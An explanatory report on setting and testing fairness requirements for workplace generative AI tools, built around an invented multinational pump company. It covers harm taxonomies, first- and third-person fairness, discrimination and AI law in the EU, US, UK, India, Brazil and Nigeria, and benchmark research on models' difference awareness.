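# Setting and Testing Fairness Requirements for Generative AI Tools at Work

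## What workplace AI tools do and how they can serve workers unequally

Generative AI is software that produces text, speech, images or computer code in response to a request in ordinary language. OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT to the public in November 2022, and within months, as Kadoma recounts in *Beyond Fairness Metrics* (2026), people were using AI tools at work to summarise meetings, draft documents and generate ideas. Software companies have since added generative AI to collaboration tools, the programs that staff already share for email, documents, chat and meetings. The organisation that makes the tool or the model inside it is the provider, and the organisation that puts the tool to use, usually the employer, is the deployer.

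An employer may buy one tool for all its staff, but they differ in language, accent, gender, race, age, disability and place of work, and a tool that works well for some may work badly for others. Workers can seldom avoid the problem by refusing to use the tool because, as Kadoma notes, workplace technologies are rarely optional in practice, even when they are officially voluntary. One response is a fairness requirement, which states in writing how well the tool must work, and for whom, in terms that somebody can test.

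### What the tools do

The most basic function is writing. A worker types a few words about what an email should say and the tool returns a full draft, or the worker pastes in a paragraph and asks for a shorter or more polite version. Microsoft says its assistant, Copilot, can write, edit and summarise in Word and help with the inbox and calendar in Outlook.

In meetings, the tool first turns speech into text and then works from that text. *Google Meet Adds AI-Powered Note-Taking for Paid Subscribers* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes a feature that writes a summary, lists action items, saves the notes and emails a recap. In Microsoft Teams, Copilot builds its recaps from chat history and calendar entries as well as the transcript. The order of these steps matters for fairness because if the transcript gets a speaker wrong, the summary repeats the mistake, and a colleague who missed the meeting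 reads only the summary.

Some tools also translate speech while people talk. In October 2026 Google (2026) extended live translation in Meet to 63 languages, in any combination within one meeting. The software detects each speaker's language and translates it into the one each listener prefers. Its limits affect workplaces unevenly. People who share a conference room with Google's meeting hardware can hear translations of remote colleagues, but the software does not translate what people in the room say for anyone else. Dial-in calls get no translation, which presumably matters most where internet connections are poor. Cheaper plans limit translation to 90 minutes per meeting, and more expensive ones to eight hours.

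Workplace AI tools also use a company's own material to answer questions such as "What delivery date did we promise this customer?" *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite* (Spataro, 2026) describes a component called Work IQ that finds the relevant information in emails, meetings, chats and documents. The quality of the answer depends on what the company has written down, and very likely on the language it was written in.

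Finally, agents carry out tasks with several steps, whereas a chatbot only returns text. *'A new OS for work'* (Constantin, 2026) describes two Microsoft agents. Cowork takes a task from a user and completes it. Autopilot runs in the cloud with its own identity and memory, keeps working while its user is away, and replies when people mention it in Teams or Outlook as they would a colleague. In November, Microsoft (2026) announced a feature that goes through a user's email, meetings and chats and suggests the next task to hand over, such as replying to a waiting thread.

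Some of the features a provider announces are not yet available to staff. Office Watch's *Microsoft Ignite 2026* (2026) counts 215 features announced at Microsoft's November conference. Of these, 76 were generally available, mostly for the company's cloud platform rather than for Word, Excel or Outlook. Cowork is generally available, but Autopilot has only begun to reach customers through an early-access programme. An employer therefore has to start by listing the functions its staff actually have in each office.

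### An example company

Marlow Pumps is an invented company that designs and sells water pumps. Of its 2,000 staff, 800 work in the United States, 600 in India, 300 in Nigeria and 300 in Brazil. They all use the same AI assistant, bought from an outside provider, for writing and meetings. English is the company's common language, but the Brazilian staff work in Portuguese among themselves. Many of the staff in India and Nigeria speak English every day, with accents and phrasing that differ between the two countries and from those of the head office in Ohio.

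Marlow does not let the assistant hire, promote or dismiss anybody. Managers do, however, ask it to tidy up their performance reviews.

### Why measures built on decisions have nothing to count

Fairness research developed around decisions, such as whether a bank grants a loan or a screening program advances a job application. These decisions can be counted. If the program advances 40 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, anyone can compare the rates and ask the firm to explain the difference.

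Three definitions recur in that research. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) examines whether each one suits large language models, the general-purpose text models that today's assistants run on.

- **Group fairness** requires some rate to be equal across groups. The rate may be the share of favourable decisions (demographic parity) or the shares of true and false positives (equalised odds).
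- **Individual fairness** requires similar outputs for similar people. Formally, the distance between two outputs may not exceed a fixed multiple of the distance between the two inputs.
- **Counterfactual fairness** requires that a person would have received the same output had that person belonged to a different group.

Suppose Marlow's assistant drafts an email. It has not accepted or rejected anyone, so there are no acceptance rates to compare. Equalised odds would also need a correct answer for each case. A lender eventually has one, when the borrower repays or defaults, but there is no single correct email. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, an OpenAI study by Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024), likewise notes that statistical parity, another name for demographic parity, applies only where there is a classification decision.

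Individual fairness can in principle apply to drafts as well as yes-or-no decisions, but it requires a measure of how similar two requests are and how similar two drafts are. Anthis and colleagues doubt that any one measure could suit all the people and purposes a general model serves. Counterfactual fairness looks easier to apply, since a tester can change a name and compare the drafts, as OpenAI did in its own test of ChatGPT. But this test changes only the name. If an engineer in Ohio had grown up in Lagos, much else would differ, perhaps including what the engineer asked for.

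Marlow also can't rely on hiding the sensitive facts. A lender can delete the "gender" column from its data (although other columns may still reveal gender), but clues to who wrote an email are spread throughout its text. Sometimes the email needs those clues. Anthis and colleagues give the example of a message about a real situation in which gender matters and the sender wants the reader to understand that.

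Anthis and colleagues conclude that no general-purpose model can be fair across all its uses. Their argument is conceptual, as they acknowledge, rather than mathematical. It is less discouraging for an employer than the paper's title suggests. Marlow needs only an assistant that works acceptably for 2,000 known people on a fairly short list of tasks, and Anthis and colleagues recommend evaluating models in specific contexts like this one.

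*LangFair* (2025), which presents a software package for measuring bias in language models, retains the older measures for cases where the model sorts things into categories and the tester can link each input to a protected group. Most of what Marlow's assistant does is not sorting, but if it were to label incoming messages "urgent" or "not urgent", the company could compare how many truly urgent messages it missed from Lagos and from Ohio.

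A tool that makes no decisions can still do harm. Kadoma, whose experiments concern faulty subtitles, suspected AI use and writing suggestions, argues that such tools affect how people are judged because they come between the work and whoever evaluates it. For example, a manager who reads a garbled transcript may well judge the speaker rather than the software.

### Five kinds of harm

An employer without a tally of decisions needs another way to work out what could go wrong. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2022) reviews 172 articles and frameworks, mostly from computing research, and sorts the harms they describe into five kinds. The examples below come from Marlow.

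Representational harm occurs when a system's output reproduces unjust beliefs about social groups, for instance by stereotyping them, demeaning them or leaving them out. A trainer at Marlow asks for a short story about a typical site visit in Nigeria, and the assistant writes one about bribes and power cuts in which an American engineer solves every problem.

Allocative harm occurs when a system's output leads to an unequal distribution of opportunities, resources or money. Suppose a manager asks an AI assistant who has the experience to lead a new project. The assistant searches meeting summaries, where staff in Ohio appear far more often than staff in Pune, and suggests four people in Ohio. The manager still makes the choice, but the assistant hasn't suggested anyone in Pune.

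Quality-of-service harm seems to be the kind that collaboration tools are most likely to cause, because it only requires a tool to work less well for some groups than for others. The tool need not make a decision or produce an offensive sentence. For example, an engineer in Pune might find that the transcript of her presentation gets her name, two part numbers and a negation wrong. Shelby and colleagues distinguish three harms that she may suffer: alienation, if she feels that the product was not meant for people like her; increased labour, if she spends twenty minutes on corrections that her colleagues in Ohio do not have to make; and loss of service or benefit, if she gives up on transcripts and loses the time they were supposed to save.

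Interpersonal harm concerns relations between people, and includes loss of control and breaches of privacy. For example, a worker might ask an AI assistant why a teammate keeps missing the Thursday call. The assistant might infer from calendar entries and a chat that the teammate is having medical treatment, and include that in its answer.

Social-system harm occurs at the scale of institutions, cultures or economies, and it can arise without any single incident causing it. Suppose that assistants everywhere handle English better than Portuguese. Brazilian offices, including Marlow's, might start keeping their technical records in English because the search works better. After some years, engineers who read only Portuguese would be unable to use their own workplace's records.

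These harms overlap, and Shelby and colleagues note that several may occur in one case. At Marlow, one can lead to the next. A poor transcript produces a summary that omits the engineer from Pune, and that summary is later used to draw up the list of candidates for the project. Testing each component separately may miss this. Anthis and colleagues draw on earlier theoretical work for the principle that fairness does not compose, meaning that a system combining two models may be unfair even if each model is guaranteed to be fair on its own.

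The taxonomy draws chiefly on academic literature, which its makers acknowledge aligns mainly with Eurocentric views of the world. A company like Marlow can use it to prompt a discussion with its offices in Pune, Lagos and Recife, but it would be a poor substitute for that discussion.

A tool with equal error rates could still leave workers unequal. In *AI Inequalities at Work*, a review for the Welsh trade union body TUC Cymru, Dencik, Brand and colleagues (2025) consider age, gender, disability, ethnicity and minority languages. They object to treating inequality as a technical fault called "algorithmic bias", and say workers can also come off worse because they are more exposed to AI or have fewer resources to take advantage of it. The same five mistakes in a transcript would probably harm a temporary worker in their first month more than a director of twenty years' standing, whom everyone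 in the meeting already knows to be competent.

### Fairness to the user and fairness to the person described

Some of the harms at Marlow fall on the person using the assistant, and others fall on a person about whom someone else is using it. Eloundou and colleagues use "first-person fairness" for fairness toward the user in the chat, and "third-person fairness" for fairness toward people whom a system ranks or assesses, such as loan applicants. The second term extends naturally to people whom a system merely describes. Most earlier research dealt with third-person fairness. Eloundou and colleagues focus on the user, reasoning that people may use chatbots more to write their own résumés than to screen those of others.

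That is a reasonable choice for a public chatbot. At work, however, people often write about one another, and one email can raise both questions. Ngozi, an engineer in Marlow's Lagos office, needs to tell the head of operations in Ohio why an order is late. She asks the assistant to draft the email from her notes: "Camila in Recife approved drawing 4 days late, supplier had sent wrong valve."

First-person fairness concerns how well the draft serves Ngozi. This includes whether it gets the facts right and strikes the tone she wanted, and whether a colleague in Ohio with the same notes would have got a better draft, or the same one without three rounds of correction. Third-person fairness concerns how the draft treats Camila, who has not used the assistant and may never see the email. "Camila approved the drawing once the supplier had replaced the valve" and "Camila failed to approve the drawing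 on time" both fit the notes, but they will give the head of operations rather different impressions of her. The second version might suit Ngozi better if she is anxious to show that the delay did not start in Lagos. A high user satisfaction score is therefore no evidence that the tool treats colleagues fairly, so an employer that wants both kinds of fairness needs a separate requirement for each.

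Eloundou and colleagues note the same overlap in a reference letter, where the writer's exchange with the chatbot also affects the candidate and the university that receives the letter. The roles mix further in meetings. When the assistant transcribes a discussion among twelve people, each of them is both a user who will rely on the notes and a person the notes describe, even if they never asked for notes.

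## Finding out which laws apply in each place of work

Laws on workplace AI mostly regulate how people use a tool, and only occasionally the tool itself. Few AI-specific duties apply when an assistant helps a worker write an email, but if a manager uses the same assistant to decide whom to hire, promote or dismiss, the employer may have to notify the people affected, keep records and offer them human review. Much older discrimination laws apply in both cases, because they bind employers whatever software they use.

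### The line between assistance and evaluation

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, regulates technology used to "materially influence" a consequential decision, such as one about employment. Output materially influences a decision if it is more than a minor factor and affects the outcome, for instance by ranking, scoring or recommending people. The law exempts tools used solely to summarise, translate or draft information for human review in administrative work.

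Suppose 25 of Marlow's American staff work in Denver, where a manager, Dana, has to review an engineer called Luis. If she writes the review and asks the assistant to correct her grammar, that is drafting, which is exempt. If she asks for a list of the projects Luis worked on, the request is probably still exempt, since the law also exempts summaries that contain no score, recommendation or other inference that influences the decision. If she asks for a rating out of five and relies on it when setting his pay, the law very likely applies. A request to "make this review more critical" is harder to classify, because the assistant may add judgements that Dana never made.

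A company that buys CV-screening software knows from the contract that it is buying an evaluation tool, but when it buys a general assistant, it can't tell from the contract how managers will use it, because they can type any kind of request into the same box. The employer has to find out how they use it and state which uses are permitted. In Colorado, a written ban has some legal value, because chat software falls outside the law if an acceptable-use policy prohibits using it for consequential decisions and nobody markets, configures or intends it for that use.

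### Direct and indirect discrimination

Three European Union directives set the basic rules on discrimination at work. Two are from 2000, one covering race and ethnic origin and the other covering religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. The third, from 2006, covers sex.

Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation because of one of these characteristics. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule or practice puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage. The employer can justify the rule or practice if it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. An employer can discriminate without meaning to disadvantage anybody.

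Suppose Marlow opens an office in Rotterdam and tells managers there to use AI meeting summaries to judge how much each person contributes. The rule is the same for everyone, but it may put Nigerian-born engineers at a disadvantage if the software leaves out more of what they say. Accent is not on the directives' list, but it is closely tied to ethnic origin. Marlow could argue that it wanted consistent assessments, which is a legitimate aim, but it would struggle to show that uncorrected summaries were necessary, since managers could check the recording or take their own notes.

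A worker in this position rarely knows how the software performs for other people. EU law eases this problem by shifting the burden of proof to the employer once the worker establishes facts that suggest discrimination. In *Danfoss*, a 1989 Danish case, the European Court of Justice considered a pay system so opaque that employees could not tell why some earned more. The court held that if women earned less on average, the employer had to prove that the system did not discriminate. An employer that bases pay on AI output it can't explain could bear the same burden.

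The law is less clear on whether a poor tool is unlawful when no decision follows from it. The directives cover working conditions, so an engineer who spends twenty minutes a day correcting transcripts might have a claim, but this is largely untested. Disability law offers a more direct route because employers must provide reasonable accommodation. A worker who stammers and gets useless transcripts can ask for a human note-taker without first proving that the tool fails disabled people as a group.

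### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds duties that depend on risk. The European Commission's public summary of the law, *AI Act*, lists tools for employment and the management of workers among the high-risk uses. The employment entry in Annex III of the Act covers systems intended for recruiting and selecting people. It also covers systems intended for making decisions on promotion, dismissal or terms of work, allocating tasks according to behaviour or personal traits, and monitoring or evaluating performance.

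The Act makes an exception for systems that pose no significant risk, including those that only improve work a person has already completed. Its preamble gives the example of software that improves the language of an existing document. Dana's grammar check would fit this exception, but an assistant that composed the review from Luis's emails and chats probably would not. The exception never applies to systems that profile people.

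The provider of a high-risk system must do most of the technical work. It must manage risks, examine its data for bias, document the system and design it so that humans can oversee it. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months. An employer must also inform workers and their representatives before using the system. *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026) points out that a deployer that repurposes someone else's system for a high-risk use takes on the provider's obligations. If Marlow configured its writing assistant to score engineers in Rotterdam, it could become responsible for documentation that only the model's maker has the information to write.

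These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, has been in force since 27 July 2026. It postponed the start of the high-risk rules for Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems already on the market by that date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. An AI assistant may not stay exempt for long, since providers update these products constantly, though not every update will count as a significant change.

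Some parts of the Act do apply in December 2026. Since February 2025 employers have been banned from using AI to infer emotions at work from faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons, so Marlow could not switch on a meeting feature that reports which participants sound bored. Providers and deployers must also take steps to support their staff's "AI literacy", the knowledge needed to use these systems sensibly. The Omnibus softened this duty, and employers need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. It is still one of the few duties in the Act that covers an ordinary writing assistant. A short lesson on which accents the transcription software handles badly would be a reasonable way to meet it.

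The Omnibus also allows deployers, under strict conditions, to process sensitive personal data to detect bias. It adds that this permission "does not create any obligation" to look for bias. An employer in Rotterdam may therefore test its writing assistant for unequal quality, but the AI Act does not require it to.

### United States federal law

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employers with at least 15 employees from discriminating by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Separate statutes cover disability and age (for workers aged 40 and over). American lawyers call direct discrimination "disparate treatment" and indirect discrimination "disparate impact".

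The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971. The company required a high-school diploma and passing test scores for its better jobs. It had not shown that these requirements measured ability to do the work, and they excluded Black applicants at a much higher rate. Congress wrote the principle into Title VII in 1991. A worker must first identify a particular employment practice and show that it causes a disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even if the employer does so, the worker can win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt.

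This procedure works much better for a promotion score than for a writing assistant. A promotion score produces a success rate for each group, but a worker whose tool produced a bad transcript would first have to persuade a court that supplying the tool is an "employment practice." The threshold for disparate treatment is lower than it used to be. In *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* (2024), which concerned a police officer's transfer, the Supreme Court held that a worker has to show only "some harm" to a term or condition of employment, which need not be significant.

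The cases so far concern AI tools used to evaluate people. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant alleges that Workday's screening software discriminated by race, age and disability. A federal judge in California ruled in 2024 that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers that used its software, and in 2025 allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of a larger group. A complaint that the American Civil Liberties Union of Colorado filed in March 2025 involves technology closer to a collaboration tool. It alleges that Intuit denied a promotion to a deaf Indigenous employee after a video interview on HireVue's platform, where automated speech recognition was likely to work worse for her. Intuit and HireVue deny the allegations.

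The federal government has meanwhile reduced its enforcement of disparate-impact rules. An executive order of April 2025, "Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy", directs agencies to give this enforcement low priority. That September, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, moved to close pending complaints that rested on disparate impact alone. Workers can still sue, because an executive order can't repeal a statute, but they are less likely to have the government's help in gathering evidence. That help matters a good deal when the evidence is on a provider's servers.

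Title VII protects American citizens who work abroad for an American company, but not their foreign colleagues there. An American engineer on a two-year posting to Marlow's Pune office could rely on it, but an Indian colleague in that office could not.

### Federal rules for buying AI

Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) explains that a second executive order, issued in July 2025, bars federal agencies from buying models that incorporate "ideological biases or social agendas", and names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example. Any language model that agencies buy must be "truth-seeking" and show "ideological neutrality".

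That December, the White House budget office set out the details in a memorandum, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). It instructs agencies to put both principles into new contracts and, where practicable, into existing ones. If a vendor violates the principles and refuses to correct the problem, the agency can terminate the contract. The Department of Energy (2026) has since applied the memorandum to its own purchasing. The memorandum lapses in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

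None of this binds Marlow. Even if the company sold pumps to the army, the memorandum would not cover AI that Marlow used for its own administration. However, Marlow's provider may well sell to federal agencies, and could change the model for all its customers as a result.

The memorandum also allows more fairness testing than its political origin might suggest. Agencies must ask vendors for an acceptable-use policy, a summary of the model and its evaluations, guidance for users and a way to report bad outputs. They may also ask for the methods and results of the vendor's bias tests, and Vought notes that comparisons across several languages will sometimes be necessary. Private customers can ask for the same documents, and a provider that has prepared them for a federal agency would find it difficult to deny having them.

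### States and New York City

Colorado's first AI law, passed in 2024, would have required companies to take steps to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but it never took effect. The state postponed it from February to June 2026, and it drew heavy industry criticism and a federal legal challenge, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. A federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026 (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). The governor signed a replacement law on 14 May. The new law drops the duty to prevent discrimination (DLA Piper, 2026, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*).

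The remaining duties are mostly about informing workers. An employer must give notice before using a covered tool in a consequential decision. If the decision goes against the worker, the employer has thirty days to explain the tool's role in plain language. The worker can correct wrong personal data and ask for a human review, which the employer must provide "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision, look at the underlying evidence and not simply default to the tool's output. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, usually after giving the employer sixty days to fix the problem.

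People can still bring ordinary discrimination claims, and the Colorado General Assembly has directed courts to divide fault between the tool's developer and its deployer. The developer is not liable for a use it neither intended nor contracted for. If Dana ranked her team with an assistant that Marlow's provider sells only for drafting, Marlow would probably be solely liable.

It is not entirely clear whether the law covers only hiring. It applies to employment that "creates or may create" a relationship between employer and employee, which might suggest that it does. But it also counts existing employees among those it protects and mentions decisions about compensation. The law firm Proskauer advises employers to check tools they use for promotion, pay and performance management as well, which seems the safer course.

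The start date is not certain either. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warns that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay the law. The detailed rules were still an interim draft in late October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, Crenshaw (2026) complains that the state has promised companies only that it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations".

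California has two sets of rules with different scopes. The state's civil-rights regulations, in force since October 2025, apply discrimination law to systems that make or facilitate employment decisions. Employers must keep the related records for four years, and evidence that an employer tested for bias, or failed to, can count in a discrimination case. California's privacy regulations on automated decisions start on 1 January 2027 and are narrower. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that they apply only where a tool substantially replaces human decision-making. A tool falls outside them if a reviewer understands its output, considers other relevant information and has the authority to decide differently. The privacy regulations would therefore not cover a manager who reads an AI rating, weighs it against other evidence and makes up her own mind, but the civil-rights regulations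 still would.

Since January 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has prohibited employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating in hiring, promotion, discipline, dismissal, selection for training or the terms of employment. Employers must also tell workers when they use AI for these purposes. "Terms of employment" is a broad phrase, and a lawyer might argue that it covers a tool that makes some staff do extra work.

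Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law that bars employers from using an automated tool to screen people for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The auditor must divide each group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. If a tool selects 40% of men and 20% of women, the ratio for women is 0.5. The law sets no minimum ratio, although federal guidelines from 1978 introduced four fifths as a rule of thumb.

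### The United Kingdom, India, Brazil and Nigeria

The United Kingdom relies mainly on its existing law. The Equality Act 2010 defines direct and indirect discrimination much as the EU directives do and requires reasonable adjustments for disabled workers. It also prohibits discrimination in access to any "benefit, facility or service" that an employer provides, which could plausibly include an AI assistant. In the best-known British case, Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier for Uber Eats, lost access to his work after facial-recognition checks failed to match his selfies to his profile picture. He brought a race discrimination claim with support from the national equality regulator. Uber settled in 2024, so no tribunal decided whether the software was discriminatory.

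Marlow's Indian staff have less legal protection. The equality provisions of India's constitution mainly bind the state, and no single statute prohibits indirect discrimination by private employers on every ground. The Code on Wages, in force since November 2025, prohibits sex discrimination in pay and recruitment for similar work, and other laws protect disabled and transgender people. Staff would have little legal basis for a claim about a tool that understands a Tamil accent less well than a Punjabi one.

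Brazil has prohibited discrimination in hiring and continued employment since 1995, on grounds that include sex, origin, race, disability and age. Its data-protection law lets people request a review of fully automated decisions, expressly including those about their professional profile. In December 2024 the Senate passed a general AI bill that would classify the use of AI to recruit or evaluate workers as high-risk. The bill also needs the lower house's approval, and Marlow should check its progress before letting managers in Recife use the assistant for ratings.

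Nigeria's constitution prohibits discrimination, mainly by the state, on the basis of ethnic group, place of origin, sex and religion. A 2018 statute protects disabled people, including at work. The Data Protection Act of 2023 gives people a qualified right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. As in Brazil, this right is of little use to someone whose manager approves the AI rating after a glance.

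### Where the rules pull apart

Illinois holds employers responsible for unequal effects and New York City requires them to measure those effects, while the federal government discourages its own agencies from pursuing such claims. This conflict has a limited effect on employers because the April 2025 order instructs federal agencies. It does not forbid companies to test their tools, and it does not suspend state law. A December 2025 order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, but employers have to comply with each law until a court blocks it or Congress overrides it.

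The larger legal risk comes after the test, when an employer acts on the result. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done much better than Black ones. The Supreme Court held that this was racial discrimination, because the city lacked strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable. Title VII also forbids employers to adjust scores on employment tests by race or sex. If Marlow found that AI ratings were lower for Black engineers, it could stop using the ratings or find a better tool for everyone, but it could not lawfully add half a point to each Black engineer's score.

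Providers face a different problem, because EU and American requirements may conflict. For high-risk systems, the EU will require providers to look for bias and correct it. American agencies may ask vendors to disclose any change they made to satisfy a foreign government's rules, and may reject models with ideological judgements built in. These requirements hardly conflict over quality-of-service harm, since nobody could reasonably call an accurate transcript of a Nigerian speaker ideological. Representational harm is more contentious. If a provider adjusts how its model portrays women engineers, a European regulator may see the change as correcting a stereotype, while an American regulator may see it as promoting a social agenda.

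### The result for Marlow

The table applies these rules to three uses of Marlow's assistant as of December 2026, including the planned office in Rotterdam.

| Office | Drafting an email | Polishing a review that a manager wrote | Rating staff or suggesting whom to promote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio | Federal and state discrimination law | The same | The same, with a much greater chance of a claim |
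| Denver | Discrimination law | Discrimination law; probably exempt from the new AI law | Discrimination law; notice, explanation and human review from 1 January 2027 |
| Rotterdam (planned) | Equality law; duty to support AI literacy | The same; probably not high-risk | Equality law and AI literacy now; high-risk duties from 2 December 2027 |
| Pune | Limited protection, mainly by sex, disability and transgender status | The same | The same, including the ban on sex discrimination in pay |
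| Lagos | Limited protection, mainly for disabled people | The same | The same, plus safeguards against fully automated decisions |
| Recife | Employment discrimination law | The same | The same, plus review of fully automated decisions on request |

A single company-wide ban on using the assistant to rate or rank staff would be simpler than separate rules for each office, because Marlow's managers supervise people across borders. For example, the AI Act may apply when a manager in Ohio uses the assistant to rate an engineer in Rotterdam, because the Act also covers companies outside the EU when people use the system's output in the EU. The ban would also support the exemption in Colorado.

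A ban would not help the engineer in Pune whose transcripts are full of mistakes. None of the AI laws described here sets a minimum accuracy for meeting transcripts or a maximum difference in accuracy between accents, so Marlow would have to set those figures itself.

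## Deciding what must be equal, and for whom

Before Marlow can set numerical fairness requirements for its assistant, it has to decide what to measure and which staff to compare. A rule that the assistant must "treat all staff equally" could mean at least three things.

- **Same answer** means that people who make the same request get the same response, whoever they are.
- **Same quality** means that the responses may differ but are equally accurate, clear and useful.
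- **Suited answer** means that each response fits the circumstances of the person who asked, and fits them as well as anyone else's response fits theirs.

### Four requests

A code fix is the easiest case. Suppose an engineer asks the assistant to repair a function that miscalculates a pump's flow rate. The right repair doesn't depend on who she is, so Marlow can reasonably demand that everyone get a repair that passes the same tests. It can't demand identical wording, because language models choose their words partly at random and may give the same engineer two different repairs for the same request. The explanation can also differ, for instance if she asks for it in Portuguese.

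Advice on parental leave, by contrast, should depend on where the employee works. Suppose an engineer in Pune and an engineer in Ohio both ask how much maternity leave they can take. Indian law generally provides 26 weeks of paid leave for a first or second child, while US federal law provides up to 12 weeks, unpaid, so an identical answer would be wrong for at least one of them. Marlow should also check that the two answers are equally good, because the assistant may well describe the American rules in detail and the Indian ones vaguely.

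An assistant that drafts salary negotiation emails needs to meet more than one standard. If a tester changes only the name from Daniel to Danielle, the assistant should suggest the same figure and argue for it just as firmly. If the email comes from Lagos instead of Ohio, the currency and the figure should change, and perhaps the formality too. The right standard is less clear where managers resent women who bargain firmly. An assistant that advised women to ask gently might help one woman get her raise, but it would also teach women in general to ask for less. Marlow would probably do better to require the same draft for men and women and let users request a softer tone.

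Finally, suppose a manager asks an AI assistant in December to write a short holiday greeting to her team. "Happy holidays" would suit everyone but is a little bland. A better greeting depends on who will read it. A team in Recife may expect Christmas wishes, a team in Lagos probably includes both Christians and Muslims, and for many staff in Pune the main holiday, Diwali, is already over. The assistant could ask who the greeting is for, or offer two versions.

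These cases suggest that Marlow should require equally good answers to every request. When identity has no bearing on the task, Marlow can also test whether the answers are the same, which is easier to check. When a known fact, such as the place of work, changes the correct answer, the assistant should use that fact, and graders must know enough to tell whether it did. For example, a grader in Ohio would struggle to mark an answer about leave in India.

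### Models that cannot tell when differences matter

Requiring answers to suit the person assumes that the model can identify when a difference between people is relevant. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) tested this ability in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, in response to errors such as Gemini's pictures of racially diverse Nazis and an answer from Claude that military fitness requirements are the same for men and women.

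One fairness benchmark has 16,000 multiple-choice questions, in eight sets of 2,000. The correct answer treats two groups differently in half of each set and alike in the other half. Four of the sets concern facts: religion by country, who is overrepresented in which occupation, American discrimination law, and grounds for asylum. One legal question is about which group a synagogue could restrict its search to when hiring an executive director. The correct answer is Reform Jews, so a model that has learned only that employers must ignore religion will get it wrong.

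The other four sets contain questions about values: which assumption about a person would be more harmful, which of two phrases is more offensive, whether anyone should try to increase a group's presence in an occupation, and who should avoid wearing something of cultural significance, such as a war bonnet.

Wang and colleagues calculated two scores. DiffAware is the share of questions calling for a distinction that the model answers correctly. CtxtAware shows how selective the model is:

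CtxtAware = correct distinctions ÷ (correct distinctions + distinctions drawn where the groups should be treated alike)

Suppose a model correctly answers 600 of the 1,000 questions that call for a distinction between two groups. Its DiffAware score is 0.60. If it also picks out one group in 200 of the questions where it should treat both groups alike, its CtxtAware score is 600 ÷ 800, or 0.75. Random guessing gives about 0.33 on both scores.

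Between September and December 2024, they ran the questions on ten models from the Llama 3.1, Mistral, Gemma 2, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 families. Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o had ranked as the fairest on two popular bias tests, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ) and DiscrimEval. BBQ tests whether a model relies on stereotypes when it answers questions about people. DiscrimEval tests whether a model's decisions on matters such as loans and jobs change with a person's age, gender or race. Gemma scored between 0.95 and 1.0 on these tests and GPT-4o between 0.97 and 0.99, but both seldom scored above 0.75 on the new questions.

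The older tests did not detect the problem because a model can pass them by ignoring group identity. Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 existing fairness benchmarks and found that 32 rewarded this behaviour. Only three both required a model to recognise differences and made clear whether they were testing facts or values. If a provider shows Marlow an excellent score on an ordinary bias test, that score is therefore very weak evidence that the assistant can handle the leave question.

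More capable models, as measured by a general knowledge exam, had better CtxtAware scores but no better DiffAware scores. Wang and colleagues also tried four prompts telling three of the larger models to be unbiased. DiffAware fell in nearly every case, particularly on the questions about values, with the asylum questions as the exception. Some models reversed correct factual answers. For example, a model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation would say, after a reminder to be fair, that neither sex was. Prompts that encouraged models to notice differences raised DiffAware but lowered CtxtAware, because the models then drew distinctions where they shouldn't have. An administrator at Marlow who adds "always be unbiased" to the assistant's standing instructions should test the leave question again afterwards.

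### How far to trust the scores

Four of the eight sets are explicitly about the United States, and Wang and colleagues say the rest probably reflect Western values too. The legal set contains only 66 distinct situations, each reworded about 15 times. Many people would dispute the answers to some of the value questions, such as those on affirmative action. Wang and colleagues accept this, and advise users to choose the sets that suit their purpose and not to average across them.

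The models are also two years old, but Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, used the four value sets to test ten models, including the recent GPT-5.6 Luna. They suspect that models can recognize when group differences matter but default to equal treatment because it is simpler. They therefore had each model first decide whether group differences matter in the situation, and then answer. They compared this method with four alternatives, including asking directly and asking the model to review its first answer. It had the highest DiffAware score in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set.

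They also searched some of the models for neurons associated with each way of answering. Disabling those linked to difference awareness cut the DiffAware score by 17% on average, and disabling those linked to equal treatment cut the corresponding score by 35%. This supports the idea that the models have the ability. However, the count of 28 covers only DiffAware, which a model can raise by always treating groups as different. Correcting the model's first decision also did not always improve its final answer.

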